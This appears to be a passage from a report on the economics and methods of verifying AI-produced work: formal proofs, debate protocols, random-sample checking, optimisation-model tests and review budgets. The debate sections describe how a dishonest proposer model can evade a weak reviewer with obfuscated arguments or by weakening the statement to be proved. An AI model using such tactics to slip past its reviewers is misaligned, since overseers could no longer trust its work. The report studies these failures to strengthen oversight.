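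AI systems have made formal proofs much cheaper to write. In 2026, dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to write the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. A mathematician held a five-year grant for the same job, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. The proof runs to 13 million lines and used about six billion output tokens from a model that Anthropic compares to Claude Fable 5.1. At that model's list price, the tokens would cost $300,000. The agents also had to formalise much of the earlier mathematics the proof relies on, which later proofs may be able to reuse. Smaller projects need far less. Anthropic's researchers formalised Vinogradov's theorem on sums of three primes in three days, using three personal Claude subscriptions.

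The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was decades old, but AI systems now also formalise new proofs soon after finding them. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. According to a Chinese news report, *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), the company obtained the proof on 18 October 2026 and finished formalising it in Lean the next day.

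We can't calculate the verification burden from these times, because a company can run many agents at once and neither project reports how many tokens the original proof took. Some of the work of writing Lean may also count as production, since Anthropic says that Claude often writes Lean while still looking for a proof and seems to use the finished parts to test its ideas.

Attempts can also fail. The Fiducia blog describes asking Claude to complete a proof in Rocq, a language similar to Lean. After four days, more than 3,000 compilation cycles and about $3,000, Claude still hadn't finished the proof. If each attempt costs $3,000 and half of them fail, each certificate costs $6,000 on average.

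### Whether the statement says what was meant

A formal proof shows only that the output satisfies the formal statement. For example, a customer may want a program that sorts lists, but the statement may require only that the result be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, and Lean would accept a proof that it does. The statement should also have required the result to contain the same items as the original list. Someone therefore has to compare the statement with the request, and a reviewer can get that comparison wrong just as it can misjudge an informal proof.

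The amount a reviewer must read varies widely. For Fermat's Last Theorem, people wrote one line of Lean, the statement of the goal, according to Anthropic's technical report. A program confirmed that this line matches the version in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Nobody has to check the wording of the 29,500 intermediate theorems, because a badly worded one can't make Lean accept a false conclusion. For software, the statement can be long. The seL4 specification is about a third the size of the C code when both are in the same notation.

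noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a release that made this reading easy. A file lists the twelve main statements and where to find them, so a reader has twelve statements to check instead of 249 pages. When noze wrote about it, AI agents had reviewed the statements but peer review had not begun.

Even when each comparison is short, a large batch of results can leave many of them undone. In October 2026, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined 372 results that OpenAI had released a few days earlier. About 156 of them (42%) came with complete Lean proofs, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

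A Lean proof may also cover less than the paper it accompanies. In December 2026, OpenAI published six papers on spaces that have the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists, which is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) points out that the papers also claim there are infinitely many. A reviewer that saw only "checked in Lean" could accept the broader claim by mistake.

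The checking program can have bugs too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean accepting an invalid few-line proof of the theorem because of a bug in every stable version up to 4.33.1. Running a second checker written by different people takes little extra effort, and a proposer would then need an exploit that works on both.

A customer can avoid some of these problems by choosing the statement to be proved before the proposer starts. A proposer that writes both the statement and the proof can make its job easier by weakening the statement.

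### Checking a computation with random questions

A reviewer can sometimes check a long computation without following every step. Suppose a proposer multiplies two tables of numbers, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, which takes a billion multiplications by the ordinary method. The reviewer picks a random list of 1,000 zeros and ones, multiplies the second table by it, and then multiplies the first table by the result. The reviewer then multiplies the proposer's answer by the original list and compares the two results. This check takes about three million multiplications. If the answer is wrong anywhere, the results differ at least half the time. Repeating the check twenty times with new random lists reduces the chance of missing an error to less than one in a million and takes about 6% of the original work.

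Repeating this check works much better than repeating an AI review. Each list is random, so there is no wrong answer that always passes and that a proposer could learn to exploit.

An interactive proof extends the idea to many other computations. The proposer and reviewer express the computation as polynomials. The proposer makes a claim about them, and the reviewer asks about a point it chooses at random. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a proposer that makes one false claim will almost certainly have to make another. Each answer leaves a smaller claim to check, until the reviewer can check the last one itself.

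In a doubly-efficient interactive proof, the proposer does a manageable amount of work and the reviewer does far less. Researchers aim for the reviewer's work to grow only in proportion to the length of the input. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) cites a general method for computations that need S units of memory. With this method, the reviewer's work grows roughly as S² and barely depends on the number of steps.

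These methods need an exact definition of the computation, but a contract review includes judgements, such as whether a clause is ambiguous, that nobody can write as polynomials. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the main theorems about interactive proofs become false when a computation relies on answers from a source that nobody can look inside.

### Adding a second strong model

Brown-Cohen and colleagues get around this limit with debate, in which two strong models compete to convince the reviewer. They have human judgements in mind, but the mathematics allows any fixed source of answers, including an AI reviewer. In the simplest version:

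1. The proposer writes out every step of its argument.
2. A second model, the critic, names one step that it considers wrong.
3. The reviewer judges only that step and decides who wins.

The reviewer makes the same number of judgements however long the argument is, and its other work grows only with the logarithm of the argument's length. The two strong models do slightly more work than the argument itself takes. The method assumes that the proposer can write out an argument that the reviewer could have checked in full, given enough time. Both models must also predict the reviewer's judgements accurately, and at least one must be honest.

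In debate, the critic checks the full argument so that the reviewer doesn't have to. Suppose an argument has 10,000 steps of 50 tokens each, or 500,000 tokens, and reading a token costs a fifth as much as writing one. For a critic with the same prices as the proposer, reading the argument costs as much as writing 100,000 tokens. A reviewer at a tenth of the price could read it all for the equivalent of 10,000. Debate is therefore a poor way to save money on arguments that the weak reviewer can check reliably by itself. It makes sense when the reviewer would miss the error in the full argument but can recognise it once someone points to it.

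Knowing that the number of judgements is fixed is not enough to set a budget, because the number can still be enormous. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a review of studies on caffeine and learning, in which one step is to exclude studies with clear flaws. People disagree about what counts as a flaw, so the proposer states how likely a judge is to see one, say 75%. If the critic objects, the reviewer collects many judgements and compares the share that report a flaw with the proposer's figure. The number needed depends on K, which measures how much the final answer changes when the judgements change slightly. For K = 1, the published procedure requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues did not try to keep the constants in their proof small, so a practical version might need far fewer.

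### Errors that neither debater can locate

Writing out the full argument takes a lot of work, so earlier forms of debate let the proposer break a claim into a few parts. The critic chose one part, the proposer broke that into smaller parts, and so on until the reviewer could judge what was left. This takes much less work, but a dishonest proposer can exploit it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a large number that is the product of two secret primes. The proposer claims that the number is prime. It divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says of each one that it contains no factor. The critic can quickly test that the number isn't prime, so it knows that at least one of the ten statements is false. But to find out which one, it would have to factor the number, and there is no practical way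 to do that. If only one range contains a factor, a guess has a one in ten chance of being right. After five rounds of splitting, the chance that every guess was right is one in 100,000.

Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. The proposer can construct one with little effort because it doesn't need to know where the error is either. Obfuscated arguments also arose in earlier debate experiments without anyone designing them.

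In prover–estimator debate, the critic estimates the probability that each part of the argument is true, rather than choosing a part to attack. The proposer then picks a part, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and earns a reward only if it is right. In the example, the critic can give each of the ten statements a 90% chance of being true. The proposer can't tell which one is false, so it will usually pick a true one, where the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If it repeats the trick, the error after the next round is about 1 point. A proposer that can't find the flaw in its own argument therefore earns very little.

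An honest proposer can win only if its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. The number ρ measures how much the doubt can grow. If each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. If two thirds of the studies on a drug found that it works, and the conclusion follows the majority, ρ is 4. If a proof needs all ten of its steps to be correct, ρ is 10, because when each step has a 10% chance of error, it could be that one of them is always wrong.

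The reviewer judges one small question at the end of each debate, but the critic's work grows with 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of parts at each split. That factor is about 33,000 for five parts and a billion for ten. With ρ = 4 and five levels of splitting, theory guarantees an honest proposer an average reward of only 1/4,096 on a scale from −1 to 1. The method is meant for training models over many debates, and its guarantee concerns the average question, so it doesn't give a team a reliable verdict on a particular output.

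An earlier version of the main theorem used a faulty definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and fixed the error.

### Rejecting fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler procedure that gives a guarantee for each question. The proposer splits its claim into parts and says which ones are true. The critic can then object that the argument is too fragile, and wins if ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise the critic picks a part at random, with probabilities it can calculate from the argument's structure, and the debate continues with that part.

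Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and the proposer says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of the proposer's 66 statements are false. A critic that checks one at random has about a one in four chance of finding a false one. If the proposer had said that only 50 papers support the claim, a single false statement could change the result, and the critic could win by objecting.

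The table extends the example to claims that need several rounds of splitting, with 99 parts per round and ρ = 4. The last column shows how many debates a team needs for a 95% chance of catching a false claim.

| Levels | Parts in the whole argument | Chance of catching a false claim in one debate | Debates needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 1/4 | 11 |
| 2 | 9,801 | 1/16 | 47 |
| 3 | 970,299 | 1/64 | 191 |

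The reviewer makes one judgement per debate, so it makes 191 judgements instead of nearly a million. Li and colleagues also prove that no procedure can do much better if it learns about the reviewer's judgements only by asking for them, because the number of questions must grow at least as fast as ρᵈ, where d is the number of levels.

Much of the work discussed in this report is fragile in this sense. A proof fails if one step is wrong, and a program can fail because of one line. When ten steps must all be correct, ρ equals the number of parts, so these debates save no work over checking every part. They suit conclusions that rest on plenty of overlapping evidence. A proposer can sometimes add such evidence, for example by writing several tests for each function, but this takes the proposer more work and helps only if the tests don't all miss the same errors.

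### One proposer and a random sample

Debate needs two models of similar ability, at least one of them honest. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) consider that assumption unrealistic and replace the critic with a random sample. Their main method works when the conclusion is robust, meaning it would stay the same even if a small share ε of the judgements behind it changed.

In outline, the proposer records all the judgements it relied on and sends the reviewer a short digital fingerprint of the record, so that it can't alter them later. The reviewer picks some at random and makes those judgements itself. It checks the rest of the computation with an interactive proof. Suppose changing any 5% of the judgements would not change the conclusion. If the conclusion is wrong, more than 5% of the recorded judgements must be wrong, and a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including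 at least one of them. The same sample size works for 10,000 judgements or a million.

The most efficient version needs a number of judgements proportional to 1/ε, plus work that grows roughly with the length of the input. It is secure only against a proposer that can't break the cryptography. Other versions are secure even against a proposer with unlimited computing power, but the reviewer does more work. If the judgements follow a low-degree polynomial, the reviewer needs only one judgement, even when the conclusion isn't robust.

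Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no method of this kind can cover every case. If a conclusion depends on every judgement, the reviewer must check them all. The method also requires the whole procedure to be specified exactly from the start, whereas Li and colleagues' debaters can work out the parts as they go.

All of these methods have a further problem when the reviewer is weak, because their theorems assume that its judgement is the standard of truth, or at least right on average. If the reviewer always accepts a certain kind of wrong step, it will still accept that step when a debate leads to it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list judges that are wrong on some questions as an open problem. A team should therefore use the proposer's real errors to measure how accurately its reviewer judges the small questions that a debate or sample would produce.

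### Almost free tests for optimisation models

Some evidence takes the proposer almost no effort to supply. Companies use optimisation models to find, for example, the cheapest delivery schedule. Each model consists of a goal and a set of limits, and a program called a solver finds the best plan within those limits. Language models can now write optimisation models from plain-language descriptions, but an optimisation model with a mistake in it often runs without producing an error message.

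Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, check these models by changing the numbers and seeing how the answer changes. Suppose a firm must deliver at least 500 boxes as cheaply as possible. A truck carries 100 boxes for $20 a trip, a van carries 40 for $10, and the firm can make at most three truck trips. The best plan costs $110. If the proposer wrote "at least three" by mistake, its model would give five truck trips for $100, which looks reasonable. The reviewer then changes the three to a six. In a correct model the cost falls to $100, but in the wrong one it rises to $120. Allowing more truck trips can never make the best plan more expensive, so the reviewer has proved the model wrong without knowing the right answer.

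Other tests set every requirement to zero and check that the cost is zero, or make one option so expensive that the solver should stop using it. The proposer's only extra task is to label where each number from the description goes in the model. A full set of tests takes about 25 solver runs and 0.014 seconds, roughly a thousandth of what it takes to write the model with a small language model, so R is about 0.001.

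The tests flagged none of 326 correct models. An older method, which flags a model when a large change to a limit barely affects the answer, flagged 54.9% of them. Li and Hai then planted nearly 7,000 errors. The table shows the share that the tests caught with and without a description of the model's correct structure. A team wouldn't normally have that description.

| Planted error | Caught with the correct structure | Caught without it |
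|---|---|---|
| Maximises instead of minimising, or the reverse | 100% | 100% |
| Limit in the wrong direction | 73% | 50% |
| Missing limit | 43% | 0% |
| One number ten times too large | 39% | 39% |
| All planted errors | 45% | 29% |

The tests could not detect about 9% of the planted changes, such as doubling every cost, which doesn't change the best plan. But serious mistakes can pass too. If the proposer wrote that a van carries 400 boxes, the model's best plan would be two van trips for $20, and the firm would deliver only 80 boxes. This mistake would pass because the model still responds to every change in the right direction. The tests can catch this kind of mistake by swapping the numbers of two interchangeable options, but the van and the truck aren't interchangeable because only the truck has a limit on its trips.

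The guarantee of no false alarms also depends on knowing what each number means. In real use, a language model has to work this out from the description, and it makes mistakes. On one benchmark, the tests flagged 155 of the 562 models that gave the right answer. About a quarter of the 155 had a real defect and were right by accident, but the rest were flagged because the description was misread. Skipping tests where the reading conflicted with the model being tested cut the 155 flags to 13. It also lowered the share of wrong models that the tests caught from 27.6% to 15.9%, so about 84% of wrong models were accepted.

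Tests this cheap work best as a first step before an AI reviewer. On a sample of 108 planted errors, the tests and a reviewer running on DeepSeek-V4-flash together caught 106. The reviewer alone would have caught 105, so the tests' main advantage is that the reviewer doesn't need to check the models they reject. If one model in six is wrong and the tests catch 15.9% of the wrong ones, they save about 2.7% of the reviews. At a thousandth of the cost of writing a model, the tests save more than they cost if a review costs more than about 4% as much as writing the model.

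## How much review capacity to provide

Cheap tests and certificates reduce the cost of each check, but a team still has to decide how much compute to set aside for checking. If every output gets a full check, the cost ratio R answers the question. For each unit of compute that the proposer uses, the reviewer uses R units. Together they use 1 + R, so review takes this share of the total:

**R/(1 + R)**

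That is 17% at R = 0.2, 76% at R = 3.2 and 93% at R = 12.4, the average ratio for the fact-checked articles.

Often the budget is fixed first. If review gets a share s of all the compute, the proposer gets the remaining 1 − s. The review ratio, meaning the reviewer compute provided per unit of proposer compute, is then s/(1 − s). Since a full check of everything takes R, the reviewed share, or the fraction of outputs that get a full check, is

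**s/((1 − s)R)**

with a maximum of 1. The third column of the table shows how much a team can produce if it checks everything without raising its total spending.

| R | Review's share of the total if everything gets a full check | Production, compared with no review | Reviewed share if review gets 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 17% | 83% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 3.2 | 76% | 24% | 8% |
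| 12.4 | 93% | 7% | 2% |

A thorough reviewer that checks few outputs can catch fewer errors than a less thorough one that checks them all. The share of wrong outputs that a team catches is the reviewed share multiplied by 1 − f, where f is the false acceptance rate. With 20% of the compute, a reviewer with R = 12.4 and f = 10% catches 1.8% of the wrong outputs. A reviewer with R = 0.25 and f = 50% can check every output and catch half of the wrong ones, though it may also reject more correct work.

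### What agent teams spend on review

Few builders of agent teams publish how they divide compute between writing and checking. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account. The team, at Meta, used about 30,000 Claude 4.5 Opus agents to translate a graduate mathematics textbook of more than 500 pages into Lean in a week, at an estimated cost of $100,000. Two reviewers examined each proposed change, one comparing the formal statements with the book and the other judging code quality.

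| Role | Agents | Total tokens (millions) | Output tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing statements and proofs, and fixing problems | 15,256 | 70,259 | 471 |
| Reviewing | 13,602 | 5,365 | 64 |
| Tracking progress and open problems | 1,188 | 8,113 | 26 |

The reviewers made up 45% of the agents but used only 6.4% of the tokens. They used about 0.08 tokens for each token the writing agents used. The ratio would probably be higher in a smoother run, because about half of the input tokens went to agents the researchers never resumed after restarting the system. Leaving those agents out would raise the ratio to at most about 0.2.

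Review needed little capacity partly because Lean checked the proofs, so the reviewers didn't have to look for mistakes in the arguments. Most changes were also only about 100 lines long. A team without a proof checker would need more review capacity. In the ChatDev runs that Salim and Khatoonabadi studied, for example, reviewing and rewriting the code took most of the tokens.

Some teams have no reviewer role. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents at Anthropic, one lead and 999 helpers, produced a second formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A grader checked the Lean proofs they submitted, a classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a monitor reviewed every action afterwards. Counting the agents in each role would miss all of this checking.

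An inexpensive reviewer can also improve results on ordinary programming tasks at an affordable cost. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* gave seven coding models the same critic, Qwen3.7-Plus, which could run its own tests but not change the code. Its output tokens ranged from 4.5 times cheaper to four times more expensive than the coding model's, depending on the model. With the critic, the models solved 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points more of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench, depending on what the critic saw, and total costs, including the cost of revising the code, rose by 13% to 25%. On SWE-bench Verified, they solved 3.9 to 6.6 points more, and total costs rose by at most 4%. Showing the critic the full record of the coding model's steps raised the critic's own cost by 29% to 43% and didn't consistently improve results.

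These figures show what teams provided, which may be less than they needed. Gloeckle's team spot-checked the most important statements but couldn't rule out that others differ from the book. The false acceptance rate at a review ratio of 0.08 is therefore unknown, and another team can't use that ratio as a target.

### Compute, reviewers and waiting time

A team can have enough compute for review and still have too few reviewers running at once. The number it needs depends on how long each check takes:

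**reviewers busy at any time = outputs arriving per hour × hours per check**

Suppose 100 proposers each finish a change every two hours, so 50 changes arrive per hour. If a check takes half an hour, 25 reviewers are busy on average. If a reviewer uses a tenth as much compute per hour as a proposer, R is 0.025, because a check takes a quarter as long as a change and uses compute at a tenth of the rate. The team needs one reviewer for every four proposers but only 2.5% more compute.

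If the team runs 20 reviewers, they finish 40 changes per hour while 50 arrive, so the queue grows by 10 every hour. After eight hours it holds 80 changes, and a new one waits two hours. After a week it holds 1,680, and a new one waits 42 hours. The queue keeps growing because its length affects neither the arrival rate nor the review rate. Adding five reviewers would only stop the growth. With 30 reviewers, the team could clear a backlog of 80 in eight hours.

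Queues also form when capacity is slightly above the average need, because arrivals bunch together and some checks run long. If a single reviewer's checks average six minutes but vary widely in length, and changes arrive at random, the average time from arrival to verdict is six minutes divided by the share of time the reviewer is idle. That is 12 minutes when the reviewer is busy half the time, 30 minutes at 80% and two hours at 95%. Many reviewers sharing one queue can run closer to capacity, since one of them is usually about to finish.

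The arrival rate has to include resubmissions of rejected work. If reviewers return half of everything they see, including resubmissions, 50 new changes per hour require 100 checks per hour. In the textbook project, about 6,800 pairs of reviewers ran for 3,490 merged changes, or roughly two pairs per merged change.

Waiting can also create more work. Gloeckle and colleagues merged approved changes one at a time through a single queue. The shared code had often changed by the time an agent's change reached the front, so the agent had to update its work and queue again. Some agents eventually gave up and reported the problem. For each report, the system started another agent, which competed for the same queue. The researchers recommend testing several changes together and searching for the faulty one only if the batch fails.

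Reviewers that build and test code also need memory and processors, which can run out before the token budget does. Martin reports that more than half of the runs with 100 agents on one shared machine had to stop or restart because these resources ran out, so each agent in the 1,000-agent team got its own small virtual machine.

When time is short, several reviewers working in parallel are better than several rounds of review. On Terminal-Bench, four critics whose comments went to the proposer together did almost as well as four successive rounds, at 19% lower total cost. In one task with a 45-minute limit, a critic confirmed that a program didn't clean up after cancelled jobs, but time ran out before the proposer fixed the problem.

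### Choosing what to check

A team that can't give everything a full check has four main options, and it can combine them.

**Slowing the proposer** keeps the reviewed share at 100%. This reduces production by a sixth at R = 0.2, which many teams could accept, but by 93% at R = 12.4. The effective loss is smaller if the extra outputs would have gone out of date while waiting for review.

**Random sampling** measures errors well but removes few of them. A team that checks 2% of its outputs leaves at least 98% of the wrong ones in place, but it can learn that something has gone wrong. Suppose an update to the proposer introduces a fault in 5% of outputs, and the reviewer recognises the fault 90% of the time. The team then needs 65 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one case. At a sampling rate of 2%, the proposer will have produced 3,250 outputs by then, about 160 of them faulty. The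 team needs to be able to trace and recall those outputs. It should also choose the sample after the work is finished so that the proposer can't prepare for the check.

**Checking by stakes** puts the compute where an error would do the most harm. Ignoring the cost of false rejections, a full check is worth its price if

**p × (1 − f) × H > R × c**

where p is the chance that the output is wrong, H is the harm an undetected error would do, and c is the cost of production. For an output that costs 10 cents, with p = 5%, f = 10% and R = 12.4, the check costs $1.24 and pays for itself if an error would do more than about $28 of harm. A high R is therefore no reason to skip review when the work itself is cheap and mistakes are expensive. The stakes should follow from something that the proposer doesn't control, such as which files a change touches or how much money a payment moves.

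**Screening** uses a cheap check to decide which outputs get the full one. Suppose a screen costs 0.1 per unit of production and flags 10% of outputs for a full check at R = 12.4. Review then costs 0.1 + 0.1 × 12.4 = 1.34, about a ninth of the cost of checking everything. If the screen flags 70% of the wrong outputs and the full check rejects 90% of those, together they catch 63%. Improving the full check can't raise that above 70%, because the other 30% of wrong outputs never reach it.

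The table compares some of these choices for 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong.

| Choice | Extra compute per unit of production | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Full check of everything | 12.4 | 5 |
| Full check of a random 10.8% | 1.34 | 45 |
| Screen, then a full check of those flagged | 1.34 | 18 or 19 |
| Screen, then replace those flagged | 0.22 | 17 |

For the same money, screening catches more than six times as many errors as random sampling. The option in the last row costs even less because it discards the flagged outputs instead of checking them. The screen flags 35 wrong outputs and 65 correct ones, and a full check mainly saves those 65. When checking costs 12.4 times as much as producing, it is much cheaper to replace all 100 by having the proposer make about 111 new outputs, of which the screen will flag about 11.

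Retrying works only if a second attempt is about as likely to pass as the first. If the screen flags outputs because the task is hard or unusual, it may flag every attempt, and the task never gets done. A sensible compromise is to retry once or twice and save the full check for tasks that keep failing the screen.

The figures also depend on how common errors are. If one output in six were wrong, as with the Django patches, 70% of the errors would be 117 outputs in every 1,000, and a screen that flagged only 100 couldn't catch them all. A team therefore has to measure the error rate before choosing the flagging rate. It should also send a few unflagged outputs for a full check, because otherwise it can't know what the screen misses. In the example, checking 1% of the unflagged outputs adds 0.11 to the cost but finds only about one missed error in every 7,400 outputs, so it takes a long time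 to estimate how many errors the screen misses.

Screening can save the most compute when it comes before production. In the first formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, agents usually checked that a statement was true before other agents tried to prove it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that this caught several false statements early. If a check takes 5 units of compute and an attempted proof takes 100, checking first saves compute when more than 5% of statements are false, assuming the check recognises them.

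Such a fault got through in the textbook project. Agents wrote two definitions of a procedure that the book takes five pages to explain, and each was wrong in a different way. Other agents proved whatever was true of the faulty definitions. Where a result was false, they left counterexamples and comments, but no agent traced the problem to the definitions. Each reviewer judged one change at a time, and Gloeckle and colleagues suspect that the reviewers' insistence on protecting existing code made the faulty definitions harder to replace.

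### When to measure again and when to stop adding reviewers

A new proposer can change R even if the reviewer stays the same. When the price of Anthropic's strongest model fell by a fifth, R rose by 25% for any team that used the same number of tokens as before. A stronger proposer's errors are also harder to catch, so the old number of repeats may no longer be enough to reach the required error rate.

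The two proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem show that the token ratio λ can rise or fall. The second team used a third as many output tokens as the first and wrote a proof a seventh as long, though the newer model doesn't account for all of the savings because the team started with 47 results from the earlier proof. If the reviewer only compares a fixed list of statements with the originals, the review takes as many tokens as before and λ triples. If the reviewer reads the whole proof, the review takes a seventh as many tokens and λ falls by more than half. The first team wrote about 49,000 lines per hour and the second about 65,000, so reviewers reading the whole second proof would have needed a third more capacity per hour to keep up, even though they had far less to read in total.

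Once every output gets a full check, extra capacity can only go to repeat checks or additional reviewers, and each of these soon adds less. On Terminal-Bench, the first critic raised the share of tasks solved from 56.8% to 62.7%. Three more critics raised it only to 65.8%, while total cost rose by a third. For code review, *When Single Agent Is Enough* (2026) found that a simple reviewer did at least as well as a more elaborate one that used far more tokens.

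Shared blind spots also limit how far more checks of the same kind can lower the false acceptance rate. If doubling the number of checks barely lowers the rate, the money is better spent on a different kind of check or on having the proposer supply a certificate. If neither is possible, the team has to accept the error rate or stop giving the proposer that kind of work.

### Verification as a limit on deployment

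Some economists expect the same shortage to limit what AI can do for the whole economy. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model every task as having a cost to automate and a cost to verify. More computing power and more recorded knowledge lower the first. The second depends on people:

**cost to verify = expert's pay × feedback time ÷ expert's experience**

Feedback time is how long it takes to find out whether something was right, which may be milliseconds for an error in a program and years for an investment in a start-up. The model includes the whole wait as a cost, even if the expert does little during it, because someone is liable for any error until it is discovered. Experienced people can judge an outcome sooner, but they charge more. If their pay rises faster than their speed, verification becomes more expensive.

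A firm automates a task if an agent costs less than a person, but it can safely rely on the result only if verification also costs less than the most the firm will pay for it. The verifiable share is the fraction of tasks that meet both conditions. Catalini and colleagues also define a measurability gap, the share of tasks that agents can do affordably minus the share that people can verify affordably. They expect this gap to widen because computing power keeps growing while automation removes the junior jobs in which people learn to judge such work. Competition pushes firms to deploy agents without checking their work, because the firm keeps the gains while others bear much of the risk.

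Their remedies include better tools for seeing what agents do, simulated practice for people, and systems that fall back on safe behaviour when oversight fails. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, reports advice that companies should scale automation only as fast as they can trust it, which amounts to slowing the proposer.

The verifiable share is more useful than the gap. Suppose agents can affordably do 80 of 100 tasks and people can affordably verify 50. The gap is 30, but the number of tasks that meet both conditions could be from 30 to 50. If agents could do 50 tasks and people could verify only the other 50, the gap would be zero even though no automated task would be verifiable. The model also treats each task as either verifiable or not. In practice, a team can choose between many combinations of cost and error rate, and sampling or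 screening may be worthwhile where a full check isn't.

A bigger objection is that the cost to verify counts only human time. If AI reviewers can do the work, more computing power lowers both costs. Catalini and colleagues call this a tempting shortcut that creates false confidence, because an AI reviewer with the same assumptions as the proposer will miss the same errors. The experiments on combining reviewers support this concern, since shared errors were common even between models from different companies. But Qwen3.7-Plus improved the average results of seven coding models at little extra cost, so AI review clearly has some value. It raises the verifiable share only for tasks on which its false acceptance rate is low enough.

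Other economists disagree about whether such a limit will last. Catalini and colleagues contrast their model with one by Pascual Restrepo, in which AI eventually does every task that growth depends on, and growth then follows the supply of computing power. If checking is one of those tasks, human verification stops being a limit. In a model by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, by contrast, production is held back by its weakest link, so automating 99% of the work achieves little if the last 1% is slow. Catalini and colleagues argue that verification is that link.

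Daron Acemoglu expects much smaller gains from AI, at most 0.66% in productivity over ten years, partly because tasks without an objective measure of success are hard for AI to learn. If he is right, many of the hardest tasks to check will also be among the last that agents can do, so fewer of them will need a reviewer.
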